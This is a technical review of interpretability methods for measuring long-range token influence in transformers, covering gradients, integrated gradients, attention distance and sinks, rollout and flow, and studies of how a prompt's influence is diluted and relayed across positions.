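At $z=-5$, the distant token's weight and the derivative are both about 0.0067. If replacing the distant word with a name that matches the head's query raises $z$ by 10, the derivative predicts that the weight will increase by less than 0.07, but it actually increases by 0.99. At $z=0$, the derivative overestimates the change. It is 0.25, so it predicts an increase of 2.5 for the same rise in $z$, but the weight can increase by only 0.5.

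This kind of error may be especially common for long-range influence. A head that attends to particular names or phrases usually gives most distant tokens almost no attention, so its gradient at those tokens is close to zero. A word swap can reveal the dependence if the new word is one the head responds to. The problem is more extreme for sparse features, many of which are exactly zero below a threshold. An inactive feature has no gradient at all, even if a different earlier word could have activated it.

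If a head already gives nearly all its weight to a distant token, the derivative of the weight is tiny, but the gradient back to that token can still be large. The head copies the token's value vector almost in full, so a small change in that vector passes through. Saturation therefore makes the gradient understate only the token's effect on where the head attends.

### Gradient times input and path integrals

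One of several proposed corrections is gradient times input, which multiplies the gradient by the embedding, $x_s\cdot g_s$. This gives a first-order estimate of the effect of setting the embedding to zero. Positive and negative effects cancel in an average unless we take absolute values first. The method also uses the same local derivative, so it doesn't correct for saturation. Maiorca and colleagues compared influence maps across 16 models. The average correlation between each model's map and the consensus of the others was 0.77 using the length of the gradient and 0.66 using gradient times input.

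Integrated gradients deal with saturation by adding up gradients along a path. Let $x$ be the embeddings of the actual text, $x'$ those of a baseline such as all zeros, and $f$ the component's value. The contribution of the token at position $s$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_s=(x_s-x'_s)\cdot\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_s}\,d\alpha ,$$

and the contributions of all tokens add up exactly to $f(x)-f(x')$. In the head example, integrating $a(1-a)$ from $z=-5$ to $z=5$ gives the correct increase of 0.99. The price is a backward pass at each of perhaps 20 to 50 points along the path. The result also depends on the baseline, and neither the zero vector nor the points in between correspond to real words.

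For a single substitution, integrating gradients along a path from the old word to the new one only reproduces the effect that one more run with the new word would measure directly. The method is more useful for dividing the effect of a whole passage among its tokens. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over many slightly noisy copies of the input, makes the gradients less erratic but still only covers inputs close to the original text.

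### How well do first-order predictions hold?

Maiorca and colleagues tested how quickly the Jacobian changes. They moved one embedding by a small step in a random direction and compared the relative change in the Jacobian block with the relative size of the step. The ratio was around one in every model and lower in larger ones. A step of 5% of the embedding's length would change the block by roughly 5%, so a linear prediction would be good. Replacing a word is a much larger step. Two embeddings of equal length at right angles differ by 141% of that length. If the ratio stayed the same over that distance, the Jacobian would change by more than its own size, and the original derivative would be a poor guide to the size of the effect.

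Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez compared linear predictions with actual interventions in GPT-2 small and medium. Their prompts listed countries and capitals and ended with a phrase such as "The capital of Spain is". They added a vector of varying size to the residual stream at one layer and position, then measured how much this changed the difference in score between two answers, such as "Madrid" and "London". In a test at layer 7 and the final token, the relative error of the linear prediction stayed mostly below 20% over a limited range of sizes, as did the error from assuming that the effects of two vectors add up. Both errors grew for larger vectors. Results at other layers and positions ranged from almost perfectly linear to strongly nonlinear.

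They also tried a change of realistic size. For each of 20 pairs of prompts (for example, one with "Spain" and one with "France"), they took the difference between the two residual streams at the final token and added it to the first prompt's run. In GPT-2 small, the gradient predicted the effect well for most pairs. However, they made this change at layer 10 of 12, at the same position as the prediction, so little of the network remained to distort it. The effect of swapping a word 300 tokens back has to pass through all the layers and at least one attention step, with many more chances for a head to shift its attention.

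In the same experiments, the response to a change at one position was strongest nearby and spread to later tokens in deeper layers. In a repetitive prompt, though, the response rose and fell with the period of the repetition. Averaging over many ordinary texts removes such peaks, so a smooth decay curve does not rule them out in individual prompts.

Liu and colleagues tested whether gradients identify the most influential tokens, which is easier than predicting the size of each token's effect. In six models from the LLaMA-3.2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma-3 families, they replaced the 5%, 10% or 20% of tokens with the highest gradient scores with zero vectors. This lowered the probability of the correct next token more than removing random tokens did. The gradient scores did at least as well as integrated gradients, both on passages that require distant context and on translation. Gradients can therefore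 rank tokens usefully even where they mispredict the size of an effect. However, the test covers only the highest-ranked tokens, not the many small values that make up the tail of an influence curve.

*Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* reports that an altered Jacobian reproduced the output for a given text almost exactly in models including Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3. The altered Jacobian treats quantities such as the attention weights as constants, although they depend on the text. It divides an existing output among the tokens that produced it, but it cannot predict the effect of a new word, because a new word would also change those quantities.

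If an error changes the size of the measured influence by the same factor at every distance, dividing the influence curve by its value at distance zero removes it. Gradients and word swaps give similar exponents in Pythia and Qwen2.5, which suggests that the error does not depend strongly on distance, at least on average. A direct test would use the same texts for both methods. Researchers could move an embedding 1%, 10% and 100% of the way to that of a replacement word and record the change at each later position. If the response is linear, the three changes will be in the ratio 1:10:100 at every distance.

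## Attention weights as an estimate of influence

A transformer computes attention weights whenever it processes a text, so researchers can read them from a single run, without swapping words or computing gradients. But a weight only describes how much a head draws on a position in the layer below, so estimating influence from it requires assumptions about what the head copies from that position and how the rest of the network uses it.

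### Mean attention distance

The simplest summary of a head is its mean attention distance. For a head at position $m$, this is

$$D_m=\sum_{n\le m}a_{m,n}\,(m-n),$$

which researchers then average over positions and texts. Here are two made-up heads at the last position of a four-token text.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Weight in head A | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
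| Weight in head B | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Length of value vector, both heads | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Heads A and B put different weights on token 1, which is an attention sink, but both divide the rest of their weight in the proportions 1:2:3. The difference in weight on token 1 makes B's mean attention distance more than twice A's. A's is $0.10\times3+0.15\times2+0.30\times1=0.9$ tokens, and B's is 2.3. If we leave out token 1 and rescale the other weights to add up to one, both have a mean distance of 0.67.

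The error grows with the length of the text. At position 1,001, a head with 70% of its weight on the first token has a mean attention distance of at least 700 tokens, even if the rest of the weight goes to the current token. At position 2,001, the minimum is 1,400.

Attention sinks are common. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues count a head as having a sink if the first token receives more than 30% of its attention, averaged over the positions of a 64-token text. Evenly spread attention would give about 7%. They found sinks even in Pythia-14M and on random sequences of tokens. In small LLaMA-style models that they trained with their default settings, about 18% of heads met the criterion. They attribute sinks at least partly to the rule that a head's attention weights must add to one. Models of up to 1 billion parameters did not develop sinks when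 they used a form of attention without this rule.

Leaving out the first token has its own drawbacks. That token may carry real content, such as a name in a title, and sinks can also form on other tokens. When Gu and colleagues let all the tokens of an opening passage attend to one another, the sink appeared somewhere in that passage instead of on its first token. Rescaling also hides how active a head is. Heads A and B look identical after rescaling, although B originally gave the three remaining tokens only a third as much weight as A did.

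Multiplying each weight by the size of the token's value vector avoids deciding which tokens are sinks. A head multiplies the value vector $v_n$ by an output matrix $W_O$ before adding it to the residual stream, so token $n$ contributes a vector of length $a_{m,n}\lVert W_Ov_n\rVert$. Gu and colleagues conclude that sinks store surplus attention and add nothing to the value computation, so this length should be small for a sink. With the value lengths in the table (measured after the output matrix), the mean distance falls from 2.3 to 1.1 for head B and from 0.9 to 0.7 for head A.

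Even with value weighting, the first token can inflate the mean distance in long texts. At position 1,001, it would account for 19% of head B's value-weighted attention and add about 190 tokens to the mean. The mean also poorly describes a head that attends to two places. If half the weight is on the previous token and half is on a token 199 positions back, the mean is 100, although the head attends to nothing at that distance. The full distribution of weights by distance avoids both problems.

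### Rollout and flow

Mean attention distance measures only a head's direct reach. To estimate total reach, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) proposed two ways of combining the weights of all layers, attention rollout and attention flow. Both start from the matrix $A_\ell$ of layer $\ell$'s weights, averaged over its heads, and mix it equally with the identity matrix $I$ to represent the residual stream. Rollout then multiplies these mixed matrices:

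$$R_\ell=\tfrac12\,(A_\ell+I)\,R_{\ell-1},\qquad R_0=I .$$

The entry of $R_\ell$ in row $m$ and column $n$ is the estimated share of token $n$ in the state at position $m$ after layer $\ell$.

Flow treats the same mixed weights as the capacities of pipes. Suppose position 400 connects to position 250 with weight 0.2, and position 250 connects to position 100 in the layer below with weight 0.4. This route contributes $0.2\times0.4=0.08$ in rollout, but in flow it can carry 0.2, the capacity of its narrowest pipe. The estimate for a token is the largest total flow that all routes to it can carry. Each token's flow is calculated separately, so the flows to different tokens can add up to more than one.

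Rollout makes the sink problem worse in a causal model. The first token can attend only to itself, so any share that reaches it stays there. If every later position gives it a share $\sigma$ of its attention in each of $L$ layers, rollout assigns it

$$1-\Bigl(1-\frac{\sigma}{2}\Bigr)^{L} .$$

With $\sigma=0.3$ and 12 layers, that is 86% of the total, and with $\sigma=0.7$ it is over 99%. These percentages also depend heavily on the equal mix with the residual stream. If attention supplied only 5% of each layer's output, as in the earlier toy model of sliding windows, the 99% would drop to 35%.

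Both methods leave out the value vectors and the feed-forward layers, and both average over heads. They use no negative numbers, so they cannot represent two contributions that cancel. They also assume that each head can read everything the previous one wrote. Maiorca and colleagues point out that a head reads from and writes to only a small part of the residual stream. If the parts used by two successive heads were unrelated, a route through both would have only about $\sqrt{d_h/d}$ of its maximum strength, where $d_h$ is the size of a head and $d$ is the size of the residual stream. This factor is 0.29 in the smallest GPT-2. Trained heads that work together use related parts, so the true loss could be smaller.

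### An exact decomposition

Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions*, keep track of the vectors themselves. They split the state at position $i$ in layer $\ell$ into one part for each earlier token $k$ and a remainder $b$ that belongs to no token:

$$x_{\ell,i}=\sum_{k\le i}x_{\ell,i,k}+b_{\ell,i}.$$

Before the first layer, the state at each position consists only of that position's own token. The parts then go through each layer as follows:

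1. Normalisation centres each part separately and divides it by the standard deviation of the whole state.
2. Each head combines the parts belonging to token $k$ at all positions, using the attention weights from the original run.
3. In the feed-forward network, a straight line replaces the curved activation function of each neuron. The line touches the curve at the value the neuron actually had, so the output is unchanged.
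4. All constants, including the intercepts of these lines, go into the remainder.

At the top of the model, each token contributes its own part of the scores for the next word. The token's importance is how much the $\log_2$ probability of the correct word drops when that part is subtracted. A value of 3 means the correct word becomes eight times less likely without the token's contribution.

The parts of the decomposition always add up exactly to the original state. But like the altered Jacobian in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, the decomposition keeps the attention weights, the normalisation and the slopes of the lines fixed, so it cannot predict the effect of a new word. Suppose a head reads the word "Spain" because the word "capital" occurred earlier. The content the head copies counts towards "Spain", but the decomposition leaves out the effect of "capital" on where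 the head reads. In models such as GPT-2 and OPT, a token's part also includes the vector for its position, which stays the same when the word is replaced.

Oh and Schuler compared their importance measure with attention in OPT-125M, a small open model from Meta, on news and other English texts. The measure correlated weakly with average attention weights in every layer. The correlation was highest in layer 1, probably because attention there applies to individual tokens rather than to states that already mix several tokens. The measure correlated somewhat better with gradients, but still weakly.

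In a sample containing the most important earlier word for each of 162,882 predictions, words further back tended to have larger effects. This is consistent with the usual decline with distance, because a distant word enters the sample only if it matters more than every closer word. It also fits the earlier finding that most predictions depend little on distant text, while a few depend on it heavily.

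Plotting the length of the same parts, $x_{\ell,i,k}$, against the distance $i-k$ could give an influence curve for each layer. Storing the parts takes a lot of memory, about 400 million numbers per layer for 1,024 tokens in the smallest GPT-2.

### Attention received in 67 models

In October 2026, Maiorca and colleagues published a large comparison of attention between models. Their measure, marginal attention, is the value-weighted attention that a token receives from all later positions and all heads:

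$$M_n\propto\sum_h\sum_{m\ge n}a^{(h)}_{m,n}\,\bigl\lVert W_O^{(h)}v_n^{(h)}\bigr\rVert .$$

The researchers computed it for 67 open models from 38 families, with 0.27 billion to 117 billion parameters, on 850 documents from 17 kinds of text. Each model read at most 2,048 tokens per document. Because the models split text into tokens differently, they assigned each token's value to its characters. They then ranked the characters and removed the average trend with position in the document before comparing models.

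| Comparison | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| One model with the average of the other 66 | 0.87 |
| Base model with its instruction-tuned version | 0.97 |
| Same family, different sizes | 0.89 |
| Different developers and training data | 0.76 |
| One model with the average for a different document | 0.02 |

Models therefore largely agree on which tokens in a text receive attention, but each model divides attention among its heads differently. This division had a correlation of 0.95 between documents within the same model, but only 0.37 between different architectures, even after averaging the heads at similar depths.

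To test whether marginal attention reflects influence, the researchers compared it with the Jacobian in Qwen2.5-0.5B on 85 documents. For each token, they summed the norms of its Jacobian blocks over all later positions. The rank correlation was 0.635 with value weighting and 0.534 when the value vectors were ignored, so marginal attention explains about 40% and 29% of the variation in the ranks, respectively. Value weighting hardly changed the agreement between models (0.87 with it and 0.86 without), so that agreement is a poor guide to how well a measure tracks influence.

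The correlation arises because, if the attention weights stayed fixed, applying a head's share of the Jacobian to a token's vector would give exactly what the head copies from that token. Adding up the lengths of these copied vectors across heads could still overstate the total if heads cancelled one another, but this effect was small. In four trained models, the combined norm was at most 17% below the value for heads writing in unrelated directions.

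Part of the correlation also seems to come from the text rather than from the model's own attention. Mamba models have no attention, yet their Jacobian measure correlated at 0.42 to 0.47 with the average attention profile of the transformers, compared with 0.50 for the transformer Qwen2.5-0.5B. Some words matter to any model that predicts text well, and the transformers' attention weights help identify them even for a model without attention.

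These correlations don't measure how influence falls with distance, because the measure adds up a token's effects on all later positions, as Mabrok and Zafari's influence score for Mamba does. Removing the trend with position also removes much of the information needed to study distance.

### How the study measured decay

The study's decay exponents of about one half to two thirds come from gradients, not attention weights. The researchers applied the one-pass gradient method to 16 transformers from six families, using 100 documents, and describe this part in an appendix.

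A pure power law with these exponents would put 37% to 50% of the influence beyond 512 tokens in a text of 2,048. The measured share is lower, between a fifth and a third, probably because the current token is so influential. The current token accounted for a median of 22% to 48% of the total by the Jacobian measure, depending on the model. Many of the sampled positions also had fewer than 2,048 tokens before them.

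The exponents raise a difficulty for the proof of the paper's main theorem, which is that smooth models with nearly identical predictions must have similar Jacobian measures. This theorem would help to explain why so many models agree. The proof assumes that the total influence from beyond a given distance stays below a limit that does not depend on text length. With an exponent below 1, this total keeps growing as the text gets longer, so the assumption can hold for arbitrarily long texts only if influence falls faster at longer distances or weakens overall as texts grow. Maiorca and colleagues mention an alternative proof, based on squared norms, that does not need this assumption.

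### Attention from 5 to 100 tokens back

In a small preprint from July 2026, *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya measured how attention weights vary with distance in Wikipedia texts of up to 512 tokens. At 30 random positions per text, they recorded the weight on the token 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 100 positions back, and averaged it over all layers and heads. The table gives the average at each distance as a percentage of the average at distance 5.

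| Model | 10 tokens | 20 tokens | 50 tokens | 80 tokens | 95 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, smallest version | 48% | 24% | 10% | 8% | 9% | 85% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 55% | 33% | 15% | 10% | 13% | 367% |
| OPT-1.3B | 62% | 42% | 21% | 18% | 19% | 257% |

The jump at 100 tokens is an error caused by the sink, because some of the readings at that distance fell on the first token of the text. If the first token receives half of GPT-2's attention, the jump could be produced by about 3% of the readings falling on it. Dangal and Shakya excluded this distance from their analysis.

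GPT-2's average attention weight roughly halves each time the distance doubles from 5 to 10 to 20 tokens. This is closer to a power law with an exponent of 1 than to an exponential decline followed by a plateau, which is how it has been described. In the word-swap tests, GPT-2's exponent ranged from about 1 in an early layer to 0.5 in the last, where influence therefore declined more slowly with distance. Attention weights may therefore understate the reach of the later layers, although the average attention weight covers all layers.

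Dangal and Shakya warn that part of the decline occurs because a longer context divides the same total attention among more tokens. This would apply if the measurements at longer distances came from later positions on average. But the isolated jump at 100 tokens suggests that attention at every distance was measured from the same positions, all at least 100 tokens into the text. Evenly spread attention would then have produced a flat curve.

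Averaging over layers also hides large differences between them. In the first layer of OPT-1.3B, attention was as spread out as if it were divided evenly among 50 tokens. By layer 23, it was as concentrated as if it were divided evenly between about two.

### Does more attention help?

Dangal and Shakya then tried to increase the influence of articles, prepositions and punctuation, which they suspected help carry context forward, by adding a constant to these tokens' attention scores in every layer and head. The largest constant, 2, multiplies a token's weight by 7.4 before rescaling. GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.2-1B showed no reliable improvement. OPT-1.3B did slightly better at short distances and slightly worse at longer ones, and LLaMA-3.2-3B did worse in a test with only two repetitions.

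The paper concludes that average attention describes processing but does not control it. The test is too weak for such a general conclusion. It checks the increase in attention only at a distance of 5 tokens, where it was 16–24%. If the chosen tokens had held 30% of the attention, the constant should have raised their share to 76%. The starting values in this check also nearly match the averages for all tokens at that distance, so it is unclear how much the chosen tokens gained. The paper does not clearly define its measure of improvement either.

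A separate experiment tested retrieval without the added attention. The models were given four invented facts, each about a different name and separated by ordinary text, and then had to rank the right name above the other three. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

| Model | Correct at 10 tokens | Correct at 80 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, smallest version | 14.5% | 10% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 35.5% | 58.5% |
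| OPT-1.3B | 36% | 84% |

OPT kept the most attention at 80 tokens and retrieved best, followed by LLaMA and then GPT-2. Retrieval therefore matched the attention curves, although Dangal and Shakya say that the difference between LLaMA and OPT is the opposite of what the curves would predict. The match is only weak evidence that attention predicts retrieval, because the three models also differ in size, training data and position encoding. The better evidence against attention as a predictor is that LLaMA and OPT retrieved more accurately at longer distances, where average attention was lower. But the spacing between the facts changed along with the distance, which may account for some of the improvement.

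Neither experiment shows whether adding attention to a distant fact would help a model retrieve it. Testing this would require increasing attention to the fact's own tokens and measuring retrieval in the same runs.

### When attention is a usable estimate

Attention weights take little compute to use and give a reasonable estimate for ranking the tokens of one text by overall influence, if the ranking uses value weighting and corrects for position. A correlation of 0.635 is enough to select candidates for a word-swap test, but not to replace the test. Attention weights also give the direct reach of a single head, once researchers have dealt with sinks. Value-weighted attention is most informative in layer 1, where direct and total reach are the same, though it still doesn't capture how a new word would change the weights.

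Attention weights are a poor estimate of the total distance over which earlier tokens influence components in higher layers, of the size of an effect, and of the influence of the most distant tokens. A small amount of weight on the first token can dominate the mean attention distance, and attention rollout makes this worse.

Average attention can also be misleading about which heads a model needs for distant information. Maiorca and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-8B by discarding three quarters of the keys and values it stores for earlier tokens, letting each head keep a share that depended on its value-weighted attention. The model scored 94.8 on a set of long-context tasks when they measured this attention while it repeated a text, but 61.1 when they measured it while the model only read the text. Its normal score was 95.4. Heads that retrieve exact wording may do little during ordinary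 reading, so their attention weights need to be measured on a task that requires retrieval.

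## How influence is relayed and diluted across positions

A word 300 tokens back can influence a later state directly, when an attention head at the later position reads from the word's position. It can also do so by relay, when heads at positions in between read the word, the states there absorb some of its content, and a head at the later position reads from those states. Both routes weaken as the text gets longer, but at different rates, and training changes the balance between them. Most of the measurements come from Xiang's unreviewed preprint of October 2026.

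### Dilution of direct reading

Suppose a text begins with a prompt of $P$ tokens, and a head spreads its attention evenly. At the $i$-th token after the prompt, the head can attend to $P+i$ tokens, so the prompt's share of its attention is

$$\frac{P}{P+i}.$$

If attention is uniform, a 30-token prompt receives half of it at the 30th token after the prompt, 3% at the 970th and 0.3% at the 9,970th. This dilution occurs because the prompt, though still fully visible, shares attention with more and more tokens. Far from the prompt, its share at the $i$-th token after it falls as $1/i$, a power law with exponent 1.

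Trained heads don't attend evenly. If the attention scores that a query gives to all visible tokens differ by at most $R$, no single weight can exceed $e^R/(P+i)$, and the prompt's share is at most

$$\frac{P\,e^{R}}{P+i}.$$

For any fixed $R$, the share of attention on any single token eventually shrinks toward zero as the text grows, but this may take a very long text. A single token whose score is 10 points above all the others still receives 69% of the attention in a text of 10,000 tokens. Dilution therefore mainly affects tokens whose scores don't stand out from the rest.

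Xiang found that attention to the prompt in the first layer of trained Qwen2.5-0.5B fell in proportion to $1/t$ on average up to 2,048 tokens, varying by about 30% above and below that trend. The prompts averaged about 28 tokens but received as much attention as 6 to 11 tokens would if attention were spread evenly.

### How relay slows the decline

In layer 1, the tokens after the prompt know nothing of it until their own heads read it. After layer 1, the state at the $j$-th of these tokens contains a share $P/(P+j)$ of prompt content, if we assume even attention and heads that copy everything they read. A head in layer 2 can read the prompt again, but it can also read all those states, which gives it an additional

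$$\frac{1}{P+i}\sum_{j=1}^{i}\frac{P}{P+j}\;\approx\;\frac{P}{P+i}\,\ln\frac{P+i}{P}.$$

With $P=30$ and $i=970$, direct reading supplies 3% and relay about 10%. Relay is stronger because the tokens shortly after the prompt attended to it when there were few other tokens to attend to, and their representations still carry that information. Each further layer can add another logarithmic factor, so relay slows the decline but doesn't stop it.

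Xiang turns this into a general limit. Take two prompts followed by the same text, and let $\delta_\ell(i)$ be the size of the difference between the two residual streams after layer $\ell$, at the $i$-th token of the shared text. Before layer 1 this difference is zero. After that,

$$\delta_\ell(i)\;\le\;K_1\,\delta_{\ell-1}(i)\;+\;\frac{K_2}{i}\sum_{j=1}^{i}\delta_{\ell-1}(j)\;+\;\frac{K_3P}{i}.$$

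The terms on the right are the difference already present at this position one layer below, the average difference over all tokens since the prompt (relay), and the direct reading of the prompt. The constants depend on the model's weights. Applying the inequality through all $L$ layers gives

$$\delta_L(t)\;\le\;C_L\,\frac{P\,(L+\ln t)^{L-1}}{t},$$

which for long texts behaves like $P(\log t)^{L-1}/t$, the same form as the limit in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*. The proof requires bounded attention scores, and residual vectors that stay clear of zero length before normalisation. Xiang checked the latter condition on the measured texts but could not prove it in general. The proof does not cover ALiBi or sliding windows.

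Like the earlier limit, this one is far too loose to be informative at the lengths anyone has measured. Even with $C_L$ set to 1, it would allow a difference of about 3 trillion at token 1,000 in a 12-layer model with a 28-token prompt. The actual constant loosens the limit much further because it contains the factor $e^R$. In untrained Pythia-160m, the scores that a query gives to different tokens typically span about 2 points. After training, they span 17 to 18 points in layers 1 to 3, so the limit would start to constrain the difference only after several hundred million tokens. In the deeper layers, the span is at least 69. The theorem therefore neither predicts nor contradicts the exponents measured in trained models.

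The theory fits untrained models better. Their attention is almost even, and in that case Xiang can solve the recursion exactly, using one number per layer (its gain) to describe how strongly the layer passes a difference on. The solution contains the same powers of the logarithm as the limit, so they are not an artefact of the proof. It closely reproduced the curves of all 15 measured layers of untrained Pythia-1b. The curve for layer 1 alone implied a prompt length of 28.8 tokens, compared with a true average of 25.7. The solution failed in the first two layers of untrained Qwen2.5-0.5B, perhaps because Qwen's feed-forward neurons process the output of the heads within the same layer, whereas Pythia's heads and neurons run in parallel.

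### The decay of the difference between two prompts

Besides the exponents given earlier for the last layers of Pythia and Qwen2.5, Xiang measured exponents for the other layers and, for Pythia-160m, at several stages of training. In each layer, Xiang scales every coordinate of the difference between the two runs by how much it varies from passage to passage, then fits the size of the result with $t^{-\alpha}$. A larger $\alpha$ means the difference shrinks faster.

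Beyond the first layers, $\alpha$ is about 0.55 to 0.7 in trained models and about 0.2 to 0.5 in untrained ones. The table shows how $\alpha$ changes in Pythia-160m during training, averaged over the four kinds of prompt.

| Training step | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (untrained) | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| 128 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
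| 256 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| 512 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| 1,000 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| 4,000 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| 143,000 (final) | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.66 |

When the distance grows 64-fold, an exponent of 0.36 shrinks the difference by a factor of 4.5, and an exponent of 0.66 shrinks it by a factor of almost 16. Training therefore makes the prompt's influence on the deep layers fade faster, which may be surprising because training teaches a model to use context. However, the exponent measures only how fast the difference shrinks, and a trained model may start from a larger or more useful difference.

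The steepness of 0.73 in layer 1 of the untrained model is what dilution predicts over this range. The prompt's share, $P/(P+i)$, hardly changes when a few tokens are added close to the prompt, so the steepness approaches 1 only at distances much longer than the prompt.

Results from untrained models are evidence that the power law does not come from the text, even though the statistical relation between words in ordinary writing also weakens with distance roughly as a power law. The weights of these models contain no statistics of any text, and their exponents changed by at most 0.01 when Xiang shuffled the sentences of the shared passages. Sentence order did matter in trained models. In the deep layers of Pythia-1b, the prompt's influence faded more slowly when the sentences were shuffled, with exponents 0.09 to 0.18 lower. Xiang suggests, but did not test, that coherent text gives these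 layers more relevant recent material, which displaces the prompt.

The larger models in the study, Pythia-1b and Qwen2.5-1.5B, had similar exponents to the smaller ones. Xiang leaves open whether this holds for even larger models. Maiorca and colleagues measured gradients and found that influence declined more slowly in larger models, which suggests that the similarity may not hold.

### Separating the two routes

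A head's output is a sum over the positions it reads, so we can split it into a part from the prompt's positions and a part from later positions. Taking the difference between the two runs for each part separates the prompt's effect into direct reading (the first part) and relay (the second). Xiang did this for all heads of Pythia-160m at three points in training. The heads' summed outputs gave exponents within 0.06 of those for the full residual stream, so leaving out the feed-forward neurons has little effect on the exponents.

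| Layer 11 of Pythia-160m | Untrained | Step 512 | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent of direct reading | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| Exponent of relay | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| Exponent of the two together | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Relay's share of the squared difference at about 1,000 tokens | 97% | 88% | 53% |

In the untrained model, the relayed part hardly fades with distance, and at long distances it accounts for nearly the whole effect. By step 512, both parts fade faster. Xiang describes this as training suppressing relay, which fairly describes the change in its exponent, but relay still accounts for most of the remaining effect at that step.

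The final model is harder to interpret because the direct and relayed parts point in partly opposite directions. Each part fades slowly, but their sum fades quickly. For example, if the direct part falls from 1.0 to 0.6 and the relayed part goes from −0.5 to −0.45, they shrink by 40% and 10%, while their sum falls from 0.5 to 0.15, a drop of 70%. Some of this opposition arises simply because attention weights must add up to one, so any attention that leaves the prompt goes to the text after it. Xiang considers only the sum reliable in this regime, so the split does not establish how much relay a fully trained model uses.

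The timing of the change is clearer. In the first table, every layer from 2 upward changes between steps 128 and 512, after roughly 0.3 to 1 billion tokens of training, and attention in these layers becomes uneven over the same period. Layer 1 keeps its untrained value until step 1,000 and only then begins to favour recent tokens. Attention sinks also develop later. In the layers checked, the first token received at most 0.3% of the attention up to step 1,000, and about 9% in layer 7 at the end of training. Sinks therefore cannot have caused the initial change in this model, although they may affect the later values.

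### Cancelling the dilution

To test whether dilution causes the decay, Xiang added a bonus to the attention scores of the prompt's tokens that grows as the text gets longer. For a reader at position $n$, the bonus is

$$s\,\ln\frac{n}{P}.$$

With $s=1$ and even attention, it multiplies each prompt token's weight by $n/P$ before rescaling. The prompt's share then settles at about one half instead of falling towards zero.

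In layer 11 of untrained Pythia-160m, the exponent fell from 0.35 to 0.06, so the decay almost stopped. In the trained model, it fell from 0.65 to 0.25. Using a separate bonus strength for each head brought the exponent to about zero but badly damaged the model, raising perplexity by at least 140%, compared with 16% for the uniform bonus.

As a control, Xiang gave the same bonus to an equally long stretch at the start of the shared text. This reduced the exponent much less, to 0.53, and raised perplexity by 10%. Even this smaller effect is consistent with relay, because the first tokens after the prompt have absorbed the most from it.

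Xiang concludes that dilution is necessary for the forgetting in these models. The result supports the slightly weaker claim that the prompt's influence fades because attention to it fades. In a trained model, attention to the prompt can fade because the number of tokens grows or because heads have learned to prefer recent ones, and the bonus counteracts both. Only the first cause exists in the untrained model, so the conclusion holds as stated there.

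The bonus also helped Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct follow an instruction to answer only in French. It stayed in French for all 2,048 tokens in 31% of samples without the bonus and 94% with $s=0.5$. But in the 1.5-billion-parameter version, a constant bonus of the same average size worked equally well, so the benefit came from more attention to the instruction rather than from matching the shape of dilution. The larger model also became far more likely to write about the instruction itself.

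When a model writes its own continuation, the prompt can also affect later tokens through the text already generated. In a small test with three prompts per model, a simple classifier could still tell which language the prompt had been in from a short stretch of generated text 512 tokens in (81% correct for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 84% for Pythia-160m, where guessing gives 50%). It could not detect a changed word, a paraphrase or a change of genre. When the continuation is the same for both prompts, the difference that the prompt's language makes inside the model fades about as fast as that of a single word, so the language signal lasted in the test because the generated text had continued in that language. All the exponents above exclude influence through generated text by design.

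### Why untrained models give different curves

Measurements on untrained models seem to disagree. Xiang found that influence declines with distance, the word-swap study found a flat curve in untrained GPT-2, and the Green-function study found no power law in randomly initialised models. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* derives an influence that rises towards the start of the text. A simple calculation, which none of these studies makes, shows that the same network can produce all of these results.

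In a single layer with even attention, the token at position $t$ gives each visible token a weight of $1/t$, so all earlier tokens influence it equally, however far back they are. A changed word's influence on later positions shrinks only because the text gets longer. If the changed word is at position 500, its influence is $1/501$ at distance 1 and $1/600$ at distance 100, a loss of about 17%. If it is at position 1, its influence falls from $1/2$ to $1/101$ over the same distances, by a factor of about 50.

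With more layers, relay adds a dependence on where the changed word stands. For a word at position $s$ and a reader at a later position $t$, the influence is approximately

$$I(s,t)\;\approx\;\frac1t\sum_{k=1}^{L}e_k\,\frac{\bigl(\ln (t/s)\bigr)^{k-1}}{(k-1)!},$$

where $e_k$ is the combined strength of all routes with $k$ attention steps. Xiang's solution for a fixed prompt and the formula in *Lost in the Middle at Birth* for a fixed reader are both versions of this expression. Moving the reader away from a fixed word lowers the influence in the long run, because of the factor $1/t$. Moving the word away from a fixed reader raises it, because $\ln(t/s)$ grows.

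| Study | What it holds fixed | One even layer | Several layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiang | Changed text at the very start | Steep decline | Slower decline |
| *Lost in the Middle at Birth* | Reader at the end | Flat | Rise towards the start |
| Word swaps in GPT-2 | Neither; averages by distance | Moderate decline | Roughly flat |

Xiang changes only about the first 30 tokens, where the decline is steepest. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* measures influence from the last of 2,048 positions. In an untrained 24-layer Qwen2-0.5B, the rank order of the gradients matched the paper's formula almost perfectly, with or without rotary encodings.

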